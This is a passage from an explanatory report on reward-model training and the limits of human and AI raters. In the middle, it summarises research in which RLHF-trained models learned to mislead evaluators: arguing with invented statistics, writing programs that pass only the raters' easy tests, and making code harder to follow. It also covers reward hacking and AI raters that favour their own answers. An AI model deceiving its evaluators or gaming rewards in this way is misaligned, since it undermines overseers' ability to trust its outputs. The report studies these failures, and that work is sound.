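Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that training a reward model on a small part of a dataset often gives most of the benefit of training on all of it. On a general test of reward models, 10,000 comparisons or a tenth of a dataset could be enough. They also flipped labels in four public datasets and trained four sizes or versions of reward model on each. Accuracy held up until they flipped 30–40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and 13 of the 16 kept more than 90%.

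Those percentages make the weaker results look better than they are, because guessing already gets half the comparisons right. Suppose a reward model's best accuracy is 70%. If it keeps 95% of that, it is right 66.5% of the time and has lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 79%, it is right about 55% of the time and has lost about three-quarters of that advantage.

Accuracy also depends only on which answer the reward model scores higher, not on how much higher. As Shen and colleagues added noise, the differences between scores shrank and the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. This helped in one way, because the reward models had been overconfident. On one dataset, the average gap between their predicted probabilities and how often they were right fell from 0.183 to 0.086. But a language model learns from the size of the difference between rewards, so smaller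 differences presumably push it less towards the better answers, while the penalty for moving away from its starting point stays the same.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrupted labels on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3, like the one NVIDIA's raters used. They either moved a label by one level, which they called a systematic shift, or replaced it with a level drawn at random. The table gives the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on each version of the labels.

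| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

In the left-hand column, each label moved up or down one level with equal probability, so the errors didn't lean towards either answer. The results therefore aren't strong evidence that systematic error is harmless. A one-level move also can't reverse a preference, because "slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie. Even with every label corrupted, no label that favoured one answer changed to favour the other. Afsharrad and colleagues credit their training method, which learns where one level ends and the next begins, but almost any method should tolerate errors that never reverse a preference.

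Random replacement also reverses fewer labels than it replaces. Three of the seven levels favour the wrong answer and one is a tie, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of them and turns another 7% into ties. The drop to 75.7% therefore occurred with roughly one label in five reversed.

### What artificial flips leave out

A generalist's mistakes fall on different comparisons from these flips. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise and found that all three did similar harm at the same error rate. In one kind, every comparison had the same chance of a wrong label. In the other two, most of the errors fell on pairs that the large reward model scored as nearly equal, where choosing the wrong answer matters little. A generalist may pick the wrong apixaban answer even though the two are far apart in medical quality. Lack of expertise can therefore cause errors on the comparisons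 where a correct label would have taught the model most.

None of the three kinds favoured a style of answer, such as confident or tidy ones. Whether errors favour a style matters more than how often they occur. The raters in the earlier case always pick the more polished answer and are right 70% of the time. If their errors were random instead, a reward model could never predict the labels well, and its confidence would drift towards 0.5, which a developer might notice. Because the errors follow polish, a reward model can predict almost every label by learning to recognise headings, and it would also do well on a test set labelled by the same raters.

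Reward hacking occurs when a model finds ways to score highly without doing what people wanted. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, attribute it to a similar interaction, between noisy labels and neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts such as length and phrasing.

The "correct" labels may also contain errors, because they came from Gao and colleagues' large reward model, which had itself learned from human preferences. If the people who supplied those preferences shared a blind spot about medicine, the model's labels would have the same blind spot, and the experiment would still count them as free of noise.

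The remedies may not carry over either. Gao and colleagues found that stronger penalties for drifting from the starting model didn't help, but that training only on the more confident preferences helped with some kinds of noise. But if all the generalists are sure that the tidier answer is better, selecting confident preferences would keep their shared mistakes.

### Training a model to win approval

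In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that imitated human judgment, without adding errors to any labels. They paid people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could tell when people were wrong.

In the reading comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Earlier readers, in groups of three to five with no time limit, had determined the correct answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

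For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model with different reward models. One reward model was trained on people's ratings of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other on about 39,000 general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model. They observed that raters checking programs wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with a rater's verdict at 0.59, close to the correlation between two raters' verdicts (0.63).

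The raters were reasonably well suited to the work. Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers for the reading task through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a training round. They hired 20 students for the programming task, mainly in computer science and electronic engineering, and kept ten. Raters had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They could run the programs, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

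| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval, the share of answers that raters thought were correct, rose in all three settings, while the share that were actually correct barely changed. To make the false positive rates comparable, Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

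An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. Training the model had pushed the average rater's accuracy below one half, where, in Condorcet's terms, a majority vote makes errors more likely. Most raters got worse (71% to 90%, depending on the setting). They were still trying, since they used their full three minutes on reading questions with both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

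The raters' written reasons show how the trained models misled them. Both the original reading model and the trained one invented evidence, but the original's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained model argued consistently and made subtler mistakes. It supported a wrong answer about the economics of open-access journals with invented statistics, and the rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

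The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed the few tests a rater was likely to try. It also split its code into fewer functions, so raters found the logic harder to follow and relied more on those tests. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and all of the rater's.

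Wen and colleagues then trained models with true correctness as the reward and had raters judge 160 of the same 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. In the reading task, nobody had rewarded the model for persuasive arguments, so its arguments were often unconvincing and raters said they were unsure. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage.

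They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

These raters were short of time rather than training. They had the passage, and earlier readers without a time limit had found the answer in it. A generalist judging the apixaban answers would not find the dose in the prompt even with unlimited time. Both models were also small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

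### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll intended to build on the study but ended up challenging it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the reading task with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They found that the training code cut the text off after about 480 tokens, so the model never saw most of the passage. They estimated that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

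The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, but not the passage, so they could score the argument only on whether it sounded right. The language model usually couldn't find the correct answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it, so training could teach the language model little except how to persuade.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full passage available to both models. They also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so most of the gain came from the passages. They did not repeat the human study or retest the other two settings. Each run used eight high-end chips for about three days, and they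 had a small academic budget.

The version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, and many companies can't afford to avoid it. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real people can't check a long document against every answer in the time available. They stand by their claim that the models learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

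Hiding the passage from the reward model is easier to defend than cutting the passages short. A reward model that never sees the passage is a fair stand-in for a generalist rating medical answers, and arguably a better one than the hurried raters in the human study. But a current chatbot may well have learned the correct dose of apixaban, whereas Wen and colleagues' reading model usually lacked the information needed to determine the correct answer. The most informative training run for specialist prompts would give the passage to the language model and hide it from the reward model. Chandna and colleagues restored or removed it for both together, so their results don't show whether a model with access to the correct answer would give it when the reward model can't check it.

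The programming result is more reliable. Cut-off text affected about 30% of the puzzles, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The programming reward also resembles a generalist rater's position more closely than it might seem, because it tested real correctness but only the easy part of it.

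The challenge also does not refute the finding that raters in the reading task, who had the full passage, still accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. It is much less certain that ordinary training produces such models than that they can fool people.

### Why the flipping studies reassure and the Wen study does not

In a label-flipping experiment, the researcher sets the error rate and training can't change it. The flips don't depend on how an answer reads, so a language model can't benefit from them by writing differently. It can learn only the weak preference for better answers that remains in the data, which is usually enough to train on when there are many labels.

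Wen and colleagues' raters made errors that depended on the answers, so the model could cause more of them by changing how it wrote. A company that measured a false positive rate of 41% before training and assumed it would stay there would have underestimated it by 24 percentage points. Collecting more labels from the same raters wouldn't have fixed this, because after training they were more likely to accept the model's wrong answers.

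Studies that flip labels at random are good evidence about careless raters but weak evidence about uninformed ones. If generalists guess at a dose, their labels resemble the flipped ones, and more data can make up for the errors. But if they favor confident wording, as Hosking's crowd workers seemed to, a language model trained on their labels can learn to produce more of it.

### Giving the same raters guidance and tools

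If models suffer because raters can't check answers, helping raters check them should produce better models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Chinese company Skywork AI in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The same raters labelled three sets of comparisons with a similar mix of subjects. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also had AI-drafted guidance on the type of task, whether it had an objective answer and what a good answer should contain. For the third, they followed the full procedure, which added search engines and AI models. Raters had to search when a task involved checking facts, and they made the final decision themselves.

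| Labels added to the starting data | Average benchmark score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| Raters working unaided | 71.4 |
| Raters with guidance | 72.1 |
| Raters with guidance, search and AI tools | 74.2 |

The unaided raters' labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which may not be a real effect. Before the experiment, Liu, Zeng and colleagues had trained reward models on all three sets and found differences of up to 0.6 points between them. Such differences are much too small to explain the 3.2-point gain with tools. The raters were the same people throughout, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better ones, although practice would have favoured whichever set they labelled last.

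The full procedure combined several kinds of help, so the result doesn't separate the effect of searching from the effect of asking an AI model. Each comparison took only ten seconds to five minutes and cost only $0.10 to $0.70, partly because AI models had checked many of the objective questions in advance. One GlobalLogic subcontractor also gave its raters five minutes per task, so tools may matter more than time.

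The team also found that unaided raters' labels matched those made under the full procedure for 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones. If the assisted labels are right, unaided raters got about one in five objective comparisons wrong. This test somewhat favours the assisted labels, because it counts every disagreement as the unaided rater's error.

When Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million comparisons that nobody had checked, the reward model did no better than the one trained on the small starting set. If the only problem had been random errors at a rate below one half, that many labels should have averaged them out. The errors may therefore have been systematic, or the extra comparisons may not have covered what the benchmarks test. Reversing the labels on comparisons that the checks had rejected did improve the reward models. That doesn't prove the errors were systematic,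 because any filter that can detect wrong labels will collect them, whatever caused the errors.

This experiment varied the raters' resources while keeping the raters the same. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to train one reward model on generalists' labels and another on specialists' labels for the same comparisons, then test both on questions with known answers. MultiPref already contains both kinds of label, so this looks fairly cheap, though Jha only compared rankings. The Skywork result gives some reason to expect a difference, since its raters produced much more useful labels once they could look things up.

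### Training only on what raters can judge

A company could also leave specialist prompts out of its preference data. NVIDIA did this with medical requests, and Google's old instruction to skip had a similar effect. The hope is that a model that learns to answer accurately on subjects raters understand will also do so on subjects they don't. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) presents it as an option when good labels exist only for an easier dataset, citing 2024 work by Hase and colleagues.

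Later results are less hopeful. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) trained models on questions of one difficulty and tested them on questions of another. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training at one level led to almost no improvement at the others. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used reinforcement learning in a similar experiment with five levels of difficulty. Models trained on the hardest two levels could also solve easy problems, but models trained on easy problems didn't improve on hard ones.

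These experiments are a somewhat harsh test of the idea because they measure whether practice on easy problems gives a model the skill to solve hard ones. A chatbot that can already work out that an 82-year-old who weighs 55 kg needs half the usual dose of apixaban only has to learn to put accuracy ahead of sounding sure. That lesson might carry over from cooking to cardiology more easily than arithmetic carries over to algebra.

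Bad lessons can carry over in the same way. On everyday subjects, confident answers may usually be correct, so raters who reward confidence there make few mistakes. A reward model trained on their labels could still learn to favour confidence and apply that to medical answers, even though no generalist rated one. Leaving out the medical prompts removes the wrong labels about doses, but also the correct labels that could have taught the reward model that confidence doesn't always indicate accuracy.

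*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that this approach removes the need to evaluate a model on the hard task only if its developers can reliably predict how training will generalise. Otherwise they have to get better at evaluating the hard task. For medical answers, that means using specialists again, but far fewer than would be needed to label the training data. By the earlier arithmetic, about a hundred accurate labels are enough to distinguish a model that gives the better answer 60% of the time from one that is no better than its rival. A few pharmacists could produce those labels in a week, even if the company couldn't afford to have them label its training data.

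## Tests of AI as rater and as the rater's assistant

A few pharmacists can label a hundred test comparisons in a week, but training data includes tens of thousands of comparisons across every field that users ask about. A company could instead use an AI rater, a model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. Whether an AI rater does better than a human generalist depends on how accurately it can check specialist details, such as the right dose of apixaban, and on what else influences its ratings.

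### Why a company would automate rating

Price is the easiest reason to quantify. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). If the apixaban prompt, both answers and the instructions come to 2,000 tokens and the model writes a 500-token verdict, one rating costs 3.6 cents. Five minutes of a rater's time costs $1.50 to $1.83 at the $18 to $22 an hour that GlobalLogic's subcontractors paid, and $25 at Surge AI's advertised rate for medical experts. The saving shrinks if the model has to repeat each rating. A fact-checking model that Google DeepMind tested in 2025 rated each sentence 50 times, and 50 ratings at 3.6 cents cost $1.80, about as much as five minutes of a GlobalLogic rater's time.

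AI raters are also much faster. Jha ran three of them on a single workstation, and each made 5,000 judgments in 49 to 122 minutes, roughly one a second. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to compare two medical answers in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

The argument that AI raters are more consistent than people is weaker, because they have inconsistencies of their own. Some change their verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that models don't get tired or misread guidelines as people do, which is plausible at least for tiredness.

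An AI rater's breadth of knowledge matters most for prompts outside a human rater's expertise. One model can judge answers to both the apixaban question and a tax law question, which would otherwise need two specialists. Companies may automate for this reason, though that is an inference. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that experts can rarely review all the data that training requires. The paper, which tests AI raters for a dental hygiene coach, also cites confidentiality, since a model that runs on an institution's own hardware can process patient information without sending it elsewhere. OpenAI might want to keep real ChatGPT conversations away from contractors for a similar reason, but that is a guess.

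Another inferred motive is to spare people disturbing material. Google's guidance required special consent forms for some harmful content, so the company evidently recognises that reading it can be a burden.

### How people and AI can divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, the AI replaces the rater. The company gives a model the prompt, both answers and the instructions, and stores the model's choice as the label.

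Alternatively, the AI rates everything first and people take the cases where its confidence is low. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls such combinations hybridisation. The company needs a measure of the model's confidence, such as how often it reaches the same verdict in 50 runs. It then accepts verdicts above a set threshold and sends the rest to raters. If 48 of 50 runs prefer Answer B, no person sees the apixaban comparison. If only 29 do, a rater gets it, but that rater may have less information about the drug than the model has, unless the company also matches prompts to specialists.

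The AI can also assist a rater who still makes the decision. It might write a critique explaining that Answer A's dose is too high for a patient over 80 who weighs 55 kg, or only find the relevant passage in the prescribing information. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The company would then be paying raters to copy the AI's verdicts and mistaking those verdicts for human judgments.

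### Early AI raters and a test for replacing people

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write the rules and a model applies them to produce feedback for training. In 2023, Zheng and co-authors found that strong AI raters, including GPT-4, agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time on mostly everyday chat prompts, a result that DeShong and colleagues cite. This doesn't show that AI raters can judge specialist answers. If the human raters can't tell whether a dose is correct, an AI rater's agreement with them is no evidence that it can.

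Figures like that don't establish whether the agreement is high enough. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to answer that question with a yes or no. It requires at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items that all of them have labelled.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model's labels or the missing rater's labels are closer to those of the remaining raters. Let $\rho_{\text{model}}$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the missing rater, and $\rho_{\text{rater}}$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that rater if a significance test supports

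$$\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{rater}} - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the money and effort that the model saves. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose that out of 100 items, the model does at least as well as a rater on 80, and the rater does at least as well as the model on 85. The model is slightly worse. With an allowance of 0.2 it still clearly passes the comparison with that rater, but with an allowance of 0.1 the sample is too small to tell whether it passes. Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger allowance for experts than for crowd workers because experts cost more, so a model can qualify to replace experts even if it is somewhat worse than they are.

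They applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, using four kinds of prompt. On nine of ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. This count is generous, because they tried up to 24 combinations on each dataset. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped, while asking for step-by-step reasoning did not bring a similar benefit.

The test scores the model by its agreement with the other raters. If two generalists prefer the tidy Answer A, a pharmacist prefers Answer B, and the model picks A, the test counts a win for the model over the pharmacist because the other two raters chose A. Calderon and colleagues offer variants that compare the model with a single expert or give better raters more weight. A company would need one of these variants for medical prompts, and it would have to know who its experts are.

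### Current AI raters compared with experts

Feng and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in medicine. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, and had 149 physicians compare answers to questions in their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The three general-purpose models then rated the same pairs, with the source of each answer hidden.

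The study ranked four systems on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. Four systems make six pairs, so there are 30 comparisons in which an AI rater could order two systems as the physicians did. The counts below are calculated from the reported correlations (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones), assuming no ties.

| AI rater | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the physicians' order (of 30) |
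|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| Several models combined | −0.067 | 14 |

Guessing would score about 15. The AI raters generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence gave the best answers, so the two groups disagreed mostly about the order of the other three. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians ranked last.

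The physicians are not a perfect standard either. They scored Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so an AI rater that reversed their order made no serious mistake. Every system tended to win on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. Length may therefore explain part of the disagreement between GPT-5.5 and the physicians. Two physicians who rated the same pair agreed about three-quarters of the time. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, and about half the physicians had accounts with it, although those without accounts preferred its answers too.

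Other results are more favourable to AI. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas from 12 fields on six qualities. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with each other's at 0.57. A sample of 72 ideas is too small to distinguish those figures, so the model did about as well as another expert would have, except on soundness, the quality most like correctness. The experts also agreed least on soundness.

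In *EuroExec* (2026), DeepSeek v4-Pro rated models' answers to European executives' decision tasks. Its scores correlated with people's scores better than people's scores correlated with each other. But it overrated the best models and underrated the worst, which made the correlation overstate how good its judgments were. A company that wants only a ranking can tolerate these exaggerated gaps, but they matter more in training.

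In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite fault in three models from 2025. They collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists, who judged AI-generated hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers. Using the same rating guide, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ones low scores. No model's scores correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped.

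Bao and colleagues then trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. It beat the leading AI raters by up to 27%, and its agreement with the scientists was higher than reviewers' agreement with one another. This result is a good argument for paying specialists even if AI does most of the rating, because their labels can train the AI rater. It also suggests that some of the weak results for AI raters come from using general-purpose models not trained for the task.

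### Agreement with the crowd and the effect of answer order

An AI rater may judge like a generalist even when it knows more. Jha tested this on MultiPref, the dataset in which crowd workers and experts had rated the same comparisons. Three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) each rated a sample of 2,500 comparisons twice, once with the answers in each order. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts.

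| AI rater | Extra agreement with the crowd (percentage points) | Verdicts that reversed when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 6.9 | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.2 | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 3.7 | 23.7% |

The middle column covers only comparisons in which the model chose the same answer in both orders. The first model agreed with the crowd 53.8% of the time and with the experts 46.9%. The models appear to have a real but modest lean toward the crowd. Over all comparisons it was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the three models the margin of error extended to zero.

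Jha doesn't know why the models lean towards the crowd. He first blamed noise in the labels, but that explanation predicted that the steadier models would lean more, and they leaned less, so he withdrew it. Developers may have trained these models on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha had no records of their training data to check. If that is the cause, an AI rater trained directly on generalists' scores, as GlobalLogic's reportedly was, could lean further.

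The effect of answer order is much larger. The first Qwen model reversed nearly 45% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. Asking in both orders exposes these cases, but the company then has to discard them or call them ties, which can use up much of the saving from automation. Output format also matters. When Jha asked one model for a bare digit instead of the same digit inside a structured record, it repeated its verdict on only 47.2% of 500 items. The change in format caused a systematic error, with 146 verdicts moving from A to B and only three moving from B to A. Jha's models were small enough to run on one workstation, and larger ones may well be steadier.

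In Haldar and colleagues' tests of news summaries, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed with experts more than with crowd workers on coherence, relevance and consistency with the article. On consistency, agreement with the experts was 0.65 for Gemma 3 and −0.35 for the crowd workers. The crowd workers were easy to outperform because they had hardly distinguished between the qualities they were rating, and the models could find every fact they needed in the article. On fluency, the models agreed with the experts no better than the crowd workers did.

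### Preference for AI-written answers

GPT-5.5's high ratings of its own medical answers are an example of self-preference. In the early tests in *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, GPT-4 and two weaker models scored their own summaries and other writers' from 1 to 5. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3 and Claude 2's summary 2, Claude 2's share of the total was 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4, where 0.5 would mean no preference. A share below 0.5 could also mean that GPT-4's summary was better, but according to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), later studies found that the bias persists after allowing for quality.

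Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

*LitReview Arena* (2026) found that an AI rater can disagree widely with experts. The experts ranked literature reviews written by people first, but a Qwen model gave those reviews an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. In chess, which also uses Elo scores, a player that far behind would almost never win. Qwen was moderately good at judging whether a draft covered the expected papers (its ratings had a 0.55 correlation with the experts'), but much worse at judging whether the evidence supported the draft's claims. A preference for its own text can't explain the result, because Qwen was rating another developer's model. It may have rated fluent, model-like prose more highly,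 as a generalist might.

The coding experiments in *The Quiet Bundling* support the explanation that self-preference comes from familiar style. Two coding agents, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, rated 25 pieces of Python, each randomly labelled as the work of Claude, Codex, a person or nobody. Neither agent meaningfully favoured code labelled as its own company's, and both rated code slightly higher when it was labelled as a person's. So removing the names from answers, as Feng and colleagues did, probably won't stop self-preference, because the model can still respond to the style of its own answers.

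In most preference data, models wrote both answers, so a general bias towards AI writing over human writing would cancel out. An AI rater's bias towards its own model family would not cancel out when only one of the answers comes from that family. A company that used its own model to compare its chatbot with a rival's could overestimate its lead. In training, the same bias could lead the rater to reward answers for sounding like its own.

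*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) sets out a way to measure self-preference. Four AI raters from different companies rate four models, one from each company, and the study recalculates each model's score without the rater from its own company. It also accounts for some raters being more lenient towards all the models, which could otherwise be mistaken for self-preference. Clinicians rate a sample as well, because all four AI raters can make the same mistake. DeShong and colleagues found no favouritism by their criterion when five AI raters scored dental hygiene coaching, which suggests that the bias varies with the task. No dental expert had graded the coaching, so their test couldn't show whether the raters were right.

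### Sending uncertain cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested whether people could make up for an AI rater's weaknesses. The test used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Skilled raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater broke each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. The human raters came from the online platform Prolific and had no particular skill in checking facts.

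The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people. Some of the gap between the AI and people comes from the scoring, because Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

People were still more accurate than the AI rater on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The human majority was right on 71.3% of them and the AI on 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

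The gain was small because people never saw most of the AI's mistakes. By these figures it made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them in verdicts it gave with high confidence. Asking a model the same question 50 times shows where its verdicts vary, but doesn't reveal an error it repeats every time. If it consistently treated 5 mg of apixaban as the dose for everyone, it would accept Answer A's dose with high confidence. To find such errors, the company would also have to send people a random sample of the confident verdicts.

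### Critiques and fact checks

In 2024, OpenAI tested AI assistance on code with CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques pointing out bugs. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT outperformed individual human reviewers, but that people working with it did no better overall than the model alone. Finding more bugs also meant inventing more, and a person can help by rejecting the invented ones. A programmer can often check a reported bug by running the code. A generalist can check a critique of the apixaban answer only if it points to something they can look up, such as the age and weight limits for the standard dose.

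AI critiques have improved much since then. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington at Harvard University. They had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 academic manuscripts for which well-paid outside experts had written 134 reviews. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and expert reviews in pairs, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it in both orders of presentation. When GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript, it chose the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

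That figure alone would prove little, even with a judge from a different company, because AI raters often favour AI writing. Better evidence comes from three former journal editors, who each compared ten pairs without knowing which review was Claude's and also mostly preferred Claude's. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human ones. This is strong evidence that a 2026 model can write a better critique than a specialist, but it doesn't show that the model would score two answers as a specialist would. Feng and colleagues found much weaker results on that scoring task.

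An otherwise good critique may still harm a rater's judgment when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of assistance on the 280 difficult sentences, with a separate group of raters for each and another group working unaided. The unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Only the raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, did significantly better, at 73.3%.

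Separating the sentences the AI judged correctly from those it judged wrongly helps explain the result. With quotations alone, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% where the AI was right, the highest of any group, but did significantly worse than people with no help where it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Warnings that the AI could be mistaken didn't prevent this over-reliance. Showing two opposing AI arguments did, but raters then did no better than without help when the AI was right, and may have ignored both arguments.

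Combining the quotations with majority votes, and again giving people only the uncertain sentences, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, since the assisted raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, after more practice, unaided raters reached 90.3% under the same arrangement, halfway between the first result and the assisted one.

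By then the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were working alone. The raters had become better at checking facts, so the AI could improve their accuracy less, and deferring to it could reduce their accuracy more. A generalist can learn to search well in a few weeks but probably won't learn pharmacology, so quotations from the prescribing information may stay useful for longer on questions like the dose of apixaban.

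## Using AI to read and process raters' notes

### What a note adds to a score

Suppose a generalist scores the apixaban comparison −2, meaning that Answer A is better, and adds, "A is clearer and kinder. Couldn't check the doses." With the score alone, the company would know only that this rater preferred A. The note shows that the rater judged clarity and kindness but not whether the doses were correct.

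Guessing a rater's reasons from the choice alone is risky. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both chatbot answers politely asked what that meant. The rater preferred the longer one because the shorter one seemed "a little snarky" in asking the user to rephrase the question in English. Someone who saw only the choice would probably guess that the rater wanted more detail.

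NVIDIA's raters wrote at least three notes for most of more than 40,000 comparisons, far more than a small team could read. A language model could do at least five things with the note about apixaban:

| Job | Result for this note |
|---|---|
| Find admissions of ignorance | Send the comparison to a pharmacist |
| Split the comment by quality | Clarity: A. Tone: A. Correctness: no judgement |
| Compare the note with the scores | Query any score the rater gave for correctness |
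| Summarise it with other notes | Add support for a rule such as "be easy to follow" |
| Use the reasons in training | Reward a model for giving the same reasons |

Google asked its raters for notes like this one, but public sources don't show how it processed them.

### Finding admissions

A checkbox labelled "I could not judge correctness" would record many such admissions without AI. A company needs a model mainly to process notes it has already collected and to find doubts that raters mention only in passing.

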